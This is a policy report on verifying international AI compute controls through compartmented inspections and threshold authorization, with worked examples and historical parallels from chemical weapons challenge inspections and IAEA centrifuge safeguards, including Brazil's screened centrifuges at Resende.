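# Compartmented Inspections and Threshold Authorization for Verifying AI Compute Controls

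## The verification problem and the two mechanisms

AI compute verification means checking what a company or state does with the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. It is needed when parties agree to a compute control, which is a rule on how many AI chips a party may hold or what it may run on them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes the threshold approach that many proposals take. Once a training run (the long computation that produces a model) passes a set number of arithmetic operations, the developer must register it, report it or submit to an audit.

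One compute control already in force is a rule on rented computing power that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a license to send chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must also identify their end users.

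A single government wrote that rule and enforces it, largely through licenses and through questions that data centers answer about their customers. An agreement between rivals needs more than this, because neither side will trust the other's claims. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on cross-border risks.

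### Why the rules target chips

An AI model comes from data, algorithms and computing hardware, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, while chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* bases its case for focusing on compute on this difference: large clusters are visible, their owners can deny others access, and an inspector can count the chips and measure their speed. Advanced AI also needs these chips. The Board adds that few companies have the necessary resources, and that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

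Compute is only a proxy for what worries governments. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that better algorithms can let a run below the threshold produce a model the threshold was meant to prevent, and that a finished model can gain new abilities by spending more computation on each answer. Verification can therefore show that a run stayed under the compute limit, but not whether the limit is set in the right place.

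### Why proof is hard

Daley writes that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold might ask for chip inventories, details of how the chips are connected and how busy they are, the network traffic and the workload itself. A rival could use the same material to learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which buildings serve national security and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. The most conclusive check would be to repeat parts of the run and compare results, but that requires the training data, the code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are often secret themselves.

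Scholars of arms control call this the transparency-security tradeoff. In a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, Coe and Vaynman identify it as the main obstacle, because monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections, which could also be used for espionage. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, which was one of several disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

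*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names three factors that affect how sharp the conflict is. The first is how sensitive the information is. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The second is how much the other side already knows, since an inspection gives nothing away if satellites and spies have already revealed the same information. The third is how specific the inspection is, which is the factor a designer can influence most. A method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the tradeoff entirely.

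*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, and so make an agreement harder to reach. Daley applies this argument to compute. Even a series of bare compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and an analyst can combine the reports with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. He describes the engineering task as separating "the compliance signal from the secret", and considers it unproven that anyone can do so against a hostile state.

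A second difficulty, largely separate from secrecy, is that a state can hardly prove it has no data centers beyond the ones it has shown. Harack and colleagues argue that the finite number of chips partly helps. If a state is known to own 100,000 chips and can account for the work of 95,000, only 5,000 remain for anything forbidden. This calculation fails if some chips were never counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that facilities remain mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner makes no effort to hide them, but that with active concealment an outsider cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Both mechanisms in this report apply to chips whose existence is known. Finding hidden chips is a separate task, largely for intelligence agencies.

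### The two parties and the covert adversary

The inspected party owns or operates the chips and must show compliance, and the inspecting party demands proof of it. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier". Under a reciprocal treaty, each state has both roles.

Either the inspected party or the inspecting party may be dishonest. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government that works with all its domestic companies and has the best hackers in the world. It also assumes that the inspected party wants to break the rules undetected and that the inspecting party wants to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data.

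Perfect security against such opponents is probably out of reach, and most designs aim for something weaker. This weaker goal comes from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cryptographers had mostly studied two kinds of opponent: one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it sees, and one that will break any rule, whatever the consequences. Aumann and Lindell placed a covert adversary between them, one who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. A protocol meets their definition if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor.

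In their protocol, one party must send the other a scrambled program, and might send a rigged one. So it sends two copies, and the receiver opens one at random to inspect it. A sender who rigs one copy gets caught half the time, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the sender avoids detection only if the rigged copy is the one left closed, so ε rises to 9/10.

Cankaya turns the idea into a rule for treaties. Cheating does not pay when

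*p × C > G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. At *p* = 0.5 the cost must be more than twice the gain; at *p* = 0.9 it need only be about 1.1 times the gain. This is why checks on a random sample can be enough. It also favors the defender, since a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time and an inspector needs to succeed only once.

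The weak point is *G*. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might cheat even if it were sure to be caught, provided that it was caught too late to be stopped. The cost *C* is also uncertain, because a mismatch in the records may come from a software fault, and a cheat who can plausibly blame a fault loses less by being caught. Aumann and Lindell stress that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, which may give an adversary the other side's private data. The parties can still respond if the inspected party is caught cheating, but an inspecting party caught stealing a model's weights still has the weights. The inspected party therefore has good reason to want stronger protection than deterrence alone.

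### Hashes, commitments, signatures and k-of-n thresholds

Four cryptographic tools recur in almost every proposal.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file, produced by a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the widely used SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless the file's contents can be guessed.

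A **commitment** uses a hash to fix a record without revealing it. Say a data center operator writes down "Run 12 used 3 × 10^25 operations" and sends the inspector only the hash. A month later the inspector asks to see the record, computes its hash and compares it with the one the operator sent. If the operator has changed even one digit, the hashes will differ. Because an inspector could hash every plausible version of such a short sentence until one matched, the operator adds a long random string to the record before hashing it. A commitment proves that the record has not changed since the operator committed to it, but not that the record was true.

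A **digital signature** shows who approved a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. If a monitoring device signs the hash of each hour's traffic log, anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the device's private key signed that exact hash. No one can produce a valid signature without the private key, but a thief who copies it can sign as well as the owner, so the reliability of a signature depends on how well the key is protected.

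A **k-of-n threshold** requires signatures from at least *k* of *n* key holders before an action can go ahead. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three key holders can authorize an action, even if the other two are absent. Two corrupt key holders cannot authorize one by themselves, but three can block one by refusing to sign.

### Evidence and permission

Compartmented inspection, which is a descriptive name rather than an established term, divides access so that each inspector or device sees only the part it needs. In Cankaya's design, for example, devices called network taps copy the traffic that servers send and receive. The inspecting party gets signed hashes of this traffic, and the inspected party keeps the traffic itself. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random and demands the records behind them. The records go into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers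 at the inspected site, which releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. The inspectors never read a customer's messages or see a model's weights.

Threshold authorization lets a large computation run only when a set number of independent parties approve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simpler precursor in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power checks for this notice before granting access. That arrangement relies on one gatekeeper, who may be careless or under pressure. In a threshold version, five approvers in different countries might each hold a key, and the chips would not continue a large run without three valid signatures. The same idea protects against abuse by the authorities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying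 International Agreements on AI* that verification can concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Neither inspection nor authorization is sufficient alone. Inspection can establish that a training run broke the rule, but it can't stop the run. Daley observes that if a regime discovers a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied, it has provided information but no warning. Authorization can block a run before it starts, but the approvers know only what the applicant tells them. If a developer asks to train a weather model and trains something else, three honest approvers will have approved the wrong run. Inspectors therefore have to check afterwards that the chips did what the approvers signed for, and the approvers need the results of those checks before they sign again.

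### An example site

The calculations in later sections use one hypothetical data center with illustrative figures. It has 100,000 accelerators (chips specialized for AI), about the size for which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed the monitoring device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. The rule forbids any training run from exceeding 10^26 operations without approval.

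The whole site performs 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With fewer chips the run takes proportionally longer:

| Accelerators on the run | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 289 days |
| 760 | 3 × 10^17 | about 10 years |

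An inspector who visits every two months could miss an entire 29-day run, and an alarm that takes five weeks to investigate would be resolved too late to stop a run that started the same day. If an H100 works at the rate assumed here, the smallest cluster in the table is the size at which the American rental rule starts to apply. A cluster that size would need a decade to reach the example limit, so the rule is far stricter about size, although it counts chips rather than operations. On the same assumption, the hidden sites that *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out would reach the limit in 29 to 289 days.

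The rule also has to define what counts as one run. Harack and colleagues note that a developer could split a large project into a thousand smaller workloads. At the example site, each workload would contain 10^23 operations and take the full cluster about 42 minutes. No single workload would come near the limit, so the inspecting party needs a way to tell that the workloads belong to the same model.

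## Deciding what each party may see

It is safer for designers to start from the exact claim that the inspected party has to prove and work back to the least information that proves it. If they start from what inspectors would like to see, they will collect too much information.

To check a cap on the number of chips at a site, an inspector can count the accelerators and compare their serial numbers with a register. The cap applies regardless of what the chips compute, so nobody needs to see the workloads. Checking a cap on a whole country's chips also requires evidence that there are no other sites, but it still doesn't require any record of what the chips did.

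Verifying a ban on unapproved training runs above 10^26 operations requires more information. The inspecting party has to know whether any run passed the limit, whether such a run had approval, and whether the declared runs account for all the work the chips did. It doesn't need to know what the model can do or what text it was trained on. The limit is harder to check when a developer splits one run into a thousand workloads. If the operator commits to the weights at the start and end of each workload, matching hashes will show that one workload continued from another. But changing a single weight breaks the match, so a closer comparison of the weights has to take place inside the auditing environment.

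If the rule permits only listed models to be deployed, the parties can agree on a list of hashes of the permitted weights. Inspectors then need proof that a listed model produced the answers that left the site. This check uses customer data rather than training data, because testing an answer requires running the customer's question through the model again.

### Which claims need which evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two subgoals. The first is to show that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, which requires checking both that the declarations are true and that the uses they describe are allowed. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, at either known or hidden sites.

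Verifying a cap on a country's chips requires only the search for hidden sites and a count at the known ones. Verifying the training limit and the list of models requires all four parts. Verifying a narrower claim, for example that a developer trained a particular model without certain data, requires only the two parts that concern declarations.

Declarations differ in sensitivity. A declaration of use can contain model weights and algorithms, which a competitor could exploit directly. A declaration of ownership reveals how many chips there are and where, which Baker and colleagues consider less sensitive.

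They then describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover all four parts without help from the others. Three of the layers are technical:

| What the inspected party must show | Features built into the chip | Network taps | Power meters and other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations are accurate | Certificates signed by the chip | Copies of network traffic | Repeating samples of the work |
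| Declared work is permitted | Tests run on the chips | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Tests on separate, trusted chips |
| Known sites do no undeclared work | A complete set of certificates | Copies of network traffic | Readings compared with declared work |
| There are no hidden sites | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Tracking chips from the factory, or servers that refuse forbidden work | Tracking chips from the factory, or servers that refuse forbidden work |

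The other three layers, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence, rely on people. Each can in principle serve all four parts, since an employee may know about a false declaration or a secret site. They expose different secrets from the technical layers. Employees can't report a false declaration unless they are allowed to read some of what their employer declared, so a whistleblower program widens access inside the company. Interviews can expose anything an employee knows, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting them to a narrow, agreed set of questions.

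A regime is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden site only 30 percent of the time, a rational cheat builds a hidden site. By the rule for covert adversaries, the loss from getting caught would then have to exceed 3.3 times the expected gain, instead of 1.1 times. A cheat might also split the work, hiding 6 × 10^25 operations in declared workloads and another 6 × 10^25 at a secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

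Extra layers make cheating harder, but every added device could also leak information. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people could start sooner but may not be reliable.

### Who sees what

The table below shows one way to divide information at the example site, assuming the training limit and the list of permitted models both apply. "Seen" means the party can read the information. "Commitment" means it holds a hash and can later demand a check, but learns only the result. "Verdict" means it learns a result without holding the hash. "Never" means it gets nothing.

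| Information | Site operator | Host government | Foreign inspectors | Third-party technical body | Chip maker | Approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers and serials | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Verdict |
| Location | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Never | Never |
| Detailed power readings | Seen | Seen | Commitment | Commitment | Never | Never |
| Cabling | Seen | Seen | Seen | Verdict | Never | Never |
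| Workload type | Seen | Seen | Verdict | Verdict | Never | Seen |
| Model weights | Seen | Never | Commitment | Commitment | Never | Commitment |
| Training data | Seen | Never | Commitment | Commitment | Never | Commitment |
| Customer data | Seen | Never | Commitment | Commitment | Never | Never |

Several of these cells are open to dispute, starting with **location**. Harack and colleagues argue that a military that depends on its AI chips won't want a rival to know where they all are, since the list could guide an attack, including a cyberattack in peacetime. Baker and colleagues reply that the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The dispute hardly matters for a civilian site with 100,000 accelerators, because rivals will already have found it by satellite. It matters more for a small military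 site, where Harack and colleagues propose using equipment that monitors the chips closely while concealing their location.

Cabling can reveal how a laboratory organizes its largest runs, but inspectors need to follow the cables to tell whether any of them bypasses the network tap. Under the table's rules, inspectors may therefore see the cables on site, and the technical body receives only the inspectors' conclusion.

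The **host government** column depends on law more than on technology. A government that works with its companies, as in Cankaya's worst case, can order an operator to hand over anything. "Never" in that column protects a company from its own government only where courts enforce it. Foreign inspectors should assume that the host knows everything the operator knows.

The **site operator** may not be entitled to everything in its column. A company that rents out chips doesn't need to read its tenants' weights or data. Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to prevent such access by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. If it worked as intended, the last three cells for a rented site would change to "Never".

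The **approvers** need to see the type and size of the workload, because that is what they are approving. They also hold commitments to the starting weights and the training data, which tie their approval to one particular run.

What inspectors may see depends on the claim they are checking, and training data is the clearest example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a draft treaty that lets an international technical body read all the training code and data of a monitored run. Its inspectors work under supervision, the operator logs what they open, and they may not take data or storage devices away. They need this access because the treaty limits training methods as well as the amount of computation, so they have to confirm that the code contains only techniques from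 an approved list. A limit on the number of operations alone could be checked without reading the code or data.

A verdict protects secrets mainly because it is short. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" releases one bit, and stealing a large model one bit at a time would take trillions of tests. Harack and colleagues would hold human assessors to the same limit of one bit per judgment, although an assessor's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped afterwards. But one bit can answer a damaging question, such as whether a site works for an intelligence agency, so the inspected party also needs a say in the choice of tests. The inspecting party will want to keep some tests secret, because a developer who knows them can prepare. Baker and colleagues suggest that the testing program could limit what a secret test does, for instance by letting it run a model but not read its individual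 weights.

### How harmless facts combine

Checking the table cell by cell is not enough, because facts that reveal little separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose a rival wants to know how much computation went into a laboratory's latest model. The laboratory has never published the figure, but it can be estimated as

*C = N × s × u × t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the share of that speed they reach in practice, and *t* the length of the run in seconds.

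The chip register gives *N* = 100,000. If the chips are H100s, the manufacturer's published specification gives *s* = 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Power readings give *t*, in this case 2.5 million seconds, because consumption jumps when the run starts and drops when it ends. The rival doesn't know *u*, but anyone in the industry can guess that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The answer is then between 7.4 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The true figure at the example site, where *u* is about 0.4, is 9.9 × 10^25, so the rival's estimate is within about 25 percent of it.

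The power readings also show how much of the site was working. If it draws 50 megawatts when idle and 150 when every accelerator is busy, a steady 100 megawatts would suggest that about half of them were working on the run, which would halve the estimate. If the laboratory releases a model soon afterwards, the rival can compare the model's quality with the computation it took, and so judge how good the laboratory's algorithms are and whether they are worth stealing.

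Inspectors could use the same formula to check a declaration, so the readings can't simply be abolished. The parties can instead change how detailed the readings are and where they go. According to Harack and colleagues, readings of a chip's power use taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, even with confidential computing switched on. Aggregated readings avoid that danger but still allow an accurate estimate of the computation. Exact times are also a risk. If several sensors record the same sharp sound or electromagnetic pulse, the differences in arrival time can reveal a hidden site's position. Harack and colleagues propose keeping such measurements inside a protected analysis system and examining the analysis code for this kind of attack.

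Even verdicts can reveal too much when inspectors receive many of them. If inspectors received an hourly answer to the question "Is a large training run under way?", they could count the hours and combine the total with the chip register to make the estimate above. Answering "Has the site broken the rule?" every Monday avoids this, because the site passes whether its chips are idle or three weeks into an approved run. A check reveals nothing beyond compliance if every compliant site would give the same answer at the same time. Reports sent whenever a run finishes fail this test because their timing reveals when the run ended.

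The table has a similar weakness. An approver knows the size of a planned run, and a foreign inspector knows the number of chips. If both work for the same government, that government can combine the two figures to work out how long the run will take. An assessment of leaks therefore has to consider together everything a government learns through all the roles its people hold.

### Who should do the inspecting

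States can inspect each other, create a new body to do it, or borrow inspectors from an existing organization. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 had the parties inspect each other. Of those in multilateral agreements, 53 percent used inspections by the parties, 26 percent by a body created by the treaty, and 21 percent by an existing outside body.

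Institutions carried out about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenges, in which inspectors investigate a suspected violation. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most when the parties are in conflict. They also found that institutions tended to get access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other concentrated on particular items. A similar division would suit the example site. Foreign inspectors could count chips and examine the seals on network taps, and a technical body could look across many sites for chips missing from the register.

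The findings come from a two-day online research sprint in April 2026 and are best treated as preliminary. Mechanisms in the same treaty are not independent, so a few detailed treaties can dominate the count. There are only thirteen challenge mechanisms, so moving two of the nine institutional ones to another category would lower the institutional share from 69 to 54 percent. The data also leave out agreements that failed because the parties could not settle on inspectors. Even the number of treaties is uncertain. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes the same 99 mechanisms but counts 33 treaties.

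Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. They favor a new organization for a multilateral AI treaty and oppose using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Chennery and colleagues would build up to an international inspectorate more slowly, starting with governments overseeing laboratories directly.

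Staffing is a problem for any such body, and it also affects secrecy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many inspectors could expect a job offer from a company whose competitors they had inspected. Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors who have seen sensitive material from working for any state or major AI company for some years. This would protect the secrets but make the job even less attractive.

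### How one draft treaty divides the work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines inspection by rivals with a new institution. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the Council keeps a register of chips, coordinates monitoring and receives declarations. The register lists the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and each country updates it at least every 90 days.

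The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 can start only after American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, have approved it in writing. This 2-of-2 threshold lets either country block such a run anywhere in the world. The limits are low for a large site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, by the draft's calculation, but the whole example site would take about four minutes. Almost any serious training there would need both signatures, so the inspectors would have to be on site almost all the time.

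The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at military and intelligence data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this different treatment unfair. These sites may also attract cheating, since a government that wanted to hide a forbidden run would prefer a place where foreign inspectors see least.

Once the Council agrees to a challenge inspection, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours to a team that both it and the accuser have approved. But the Council decides by consensus, so the draft, read literally, lets the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most, veto inspections of their own sites.

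The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that neither country will accept a conclusion it has not reached through its own analysis. The technical body is therefore not a separate compartment from those two governments, and a French or Indian laboratory that declares a training run to it is also declaring the run to Washington and Beijing. The draft is unclear about whether this sharing extends to copies of models. Developers must give the technical body copies of a monitored model on request, but another article bars countries from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A final text would have to settle which provision prevails. One solution would be to give both governments the commitments and verdicts and keep the underlying records at the inspected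 site, but each would then have to accept results from an auditing environment that it doesn't fully control.

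## Partial access in chemical and nuclear inspections

Managed access lets an inspected party cover or withhold sensitive things but still requires it to show whether it is complying. The practice is much older than any plan to inspect data centers. Chemical and nuclear treaties have allowed states to shroud equipment, screen off machines and cover warheads before inspectors count them. Past inspections show which restrictions inspectors could work with, although some of the rules have never been tested in practice.

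### Chemical weapons: a right to cover and a duty to explain

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. A state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that these inspections may take place at any facility, declared or undeclared. The suspect site could be an air base or a drug factory with secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, so Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out in detail what the host may hide. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the annexes are as legally binding as the treaty's articles.

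Part X, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, allows the host to remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud displays and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that display data. The host may limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

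Random selection works best against a violation spread across many buildings. Suppose a base has 40 similar buildings and inspectors may choose 10 at random. If one building holds chemical weapons, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If three do, their chance of choosing at least one is 59 percent.

Limiting sample analysis to listed chemicals makes it close to a yes-or-no test. A full analysis of dust from a drug factory might reveal an unpatented product, while a search for listed chemicals reveals only whether those chemicals are present. But such a search misses anything that is not on the list. Novichok nerve agents were added to the treaty's lists only in June 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, so an earlier inspection restricted to listed chemicals could have missed them. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by listing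 the training methods it permits, so any new method is forbidden until someone adds it to the list.

In exchange for these rights, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. The inspectors must also assess in their report how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job, which puts any excessive concealment on record.

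Part X also gives the host a good deal of time. The table shows the latest times allowed at an undeclared site.

| Time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host knows which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The host has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
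| 36 hours after | The team has reached the perimeter |
| 108 hours after | The team has access inside the perimeter |

A host can have five days between learning of an inspection and opening the doors. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits, search departing trucks under managed access, and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars. The delay is tolerable because production equipment is bulky and nerve agents leave residues that are hard to remove completely in five days. Once it begins, the inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

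Nobody knows how well this would work against a hostile host, because no challenge inspection has ever taken place. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025), the Director-General confirmed that no state had requested one since the treaty came into force. Inspectors practice the procedure in exercises. When states have had real suspicions, they have preferred other kinds of mission, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, November 2026), Britain called on the OPCW to identify who had used chemical agents in Ukraine, and on Sudan to complete a national investigation.

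The rules may explain some of this reluctance. The accuser must name the site and give all appropriate information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The voting rule does not seem to be the obstacle, since under Article IX the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. An inspection would be much easier to block under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires its Council to decide by consensus.

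Long disuse also has practical effects. The OPCW reported that, by the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated the points where inspectors would enter the country, and 107 had supplied no record of the radio frequencies a team could use. An AI agreement that kept challenge inspections in reserve would need regular drills, because otherwise its inspectors might be delayed on arrival while evidence disappeared.

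### Uranium enrichment: seeing the pipes but not the machines

Nuclear inspectors have much more practical experience with partial access. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs need. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas and raises that share slightly, so an enrichment plant connects many centrifuges into groups called cascades. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending largely on how the operator connects the cascades and how many times the gas passes through them.

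An inspector at a centrifuge plant can look for misuse by following the pipes and measuring the gas, without learning how the centrifuges work. According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis et al., 2009), the IAEA does not need to check the internal details of the rotors, bearings and housings, which governments and operators regard as highly sensitive.

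It took a long time to agree on this division. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released government documents to show that disputes, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body. After two and a half years of study, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*.

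Under this approach, inspectors arrive at times the country can't predict. Durst and colleagues report that inspectors typically ask to enter the cascade hall within two hours of giving notice and make 4 to 14 visits a year. Escorts may take them along a route agreed beforehand. The inspectors look for changes in the piping and for unreported equipment that could feed in or draw off uranium. They may also measure the gas through the pipe walls or wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the project recommended a "go/no-go" instrument for use inside the halls, which gives a yes-or-no answer about enrichment instead of an exact figure.

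Inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs to spot changes, but the photographs contain sensitive design information. They normally stay at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities, so neither side can open it unnoticed. Cryptographic commitments likewise let inspectors detect changes to records that stay at a data center.

The IAEA aims to detect the production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within one month. If visits fell at random, 4 a year would give a 28 percent chance of at least one visit during 30 days of misuse, and 14 a year would give 68 percent. These figures understate the chance of detection because inspectors also weigh and measure the uranium outside the halls, and a later visit can find traces of highly enriched uranium left on surfaces. Two hours' notice is also too short to reconnect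 a cascade and clean up the evidence.

Some restrictions have weakened the approach. Durst and colleagues note that certain countries don't allow these visits at night, on weekends or on holidays, so an operator who wants to cheat knows when inspectors won't come. Plants seldom let inspectors take uranium samples inside the halls, although the IAEA's criteria provide for it. Durst and colleagues also warn that an operator who conceals too much equipment may leave the IAEA unable to meet its objectives.

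Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed centrifuges jointly, and during the project they also struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, Walker found, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle inspection terms for the plant at Almelo on their own. Any one of the three could have disclosed technology that belonged to all of them. An AI developer, a cloud company and a chip maker are in a similar position when an inspection of one site involves secrets belonging to all three.

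### Screened centrifuges at Resende

Brazil tested the limits of this approach in 2004 at its new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The Arms Control Association reported that in April, Brazil barred inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components. They could examine the plant's surroundings and monitor the uranium entering and leaving, but this would not have told them how the cascades were connected.

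Brazil argued that it had valuable technology to protect. Its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, and Brazil reportedly feared that two hours' notice of a visit was too little time to cover them. In October it proposed panels that would leave the pipes and valves visible but hide the other components, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Permanent panels would also remove the need to put up covers after inspectors called.

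Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in November 2004 that apparently allowed Brazil to keep the bearings in the plant's first module covered. The IAEA accepted this as compatible with "credible inspections", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). This conclusion is reasonable on the question of whether Resende makes bomb material, since most of the evidence comes from the piping and the uranium measurements.

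The screens left open the question of where Brazil's centrifuges came from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suspected that Brazil wanted to hide their origin. In December 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium. German authorities wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project says there is evidence that he and other experts also helped Brazil. Inspectors who saw the whole machine might have recognized Urenco's design. The suspicion remains unproven, and inspectors could not tell from the screens alone whether Brazil was protecting its own invention or hiding a stolen design. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* notes that doubts about the extent and purpose of Brazil's program persisted after the agreement.

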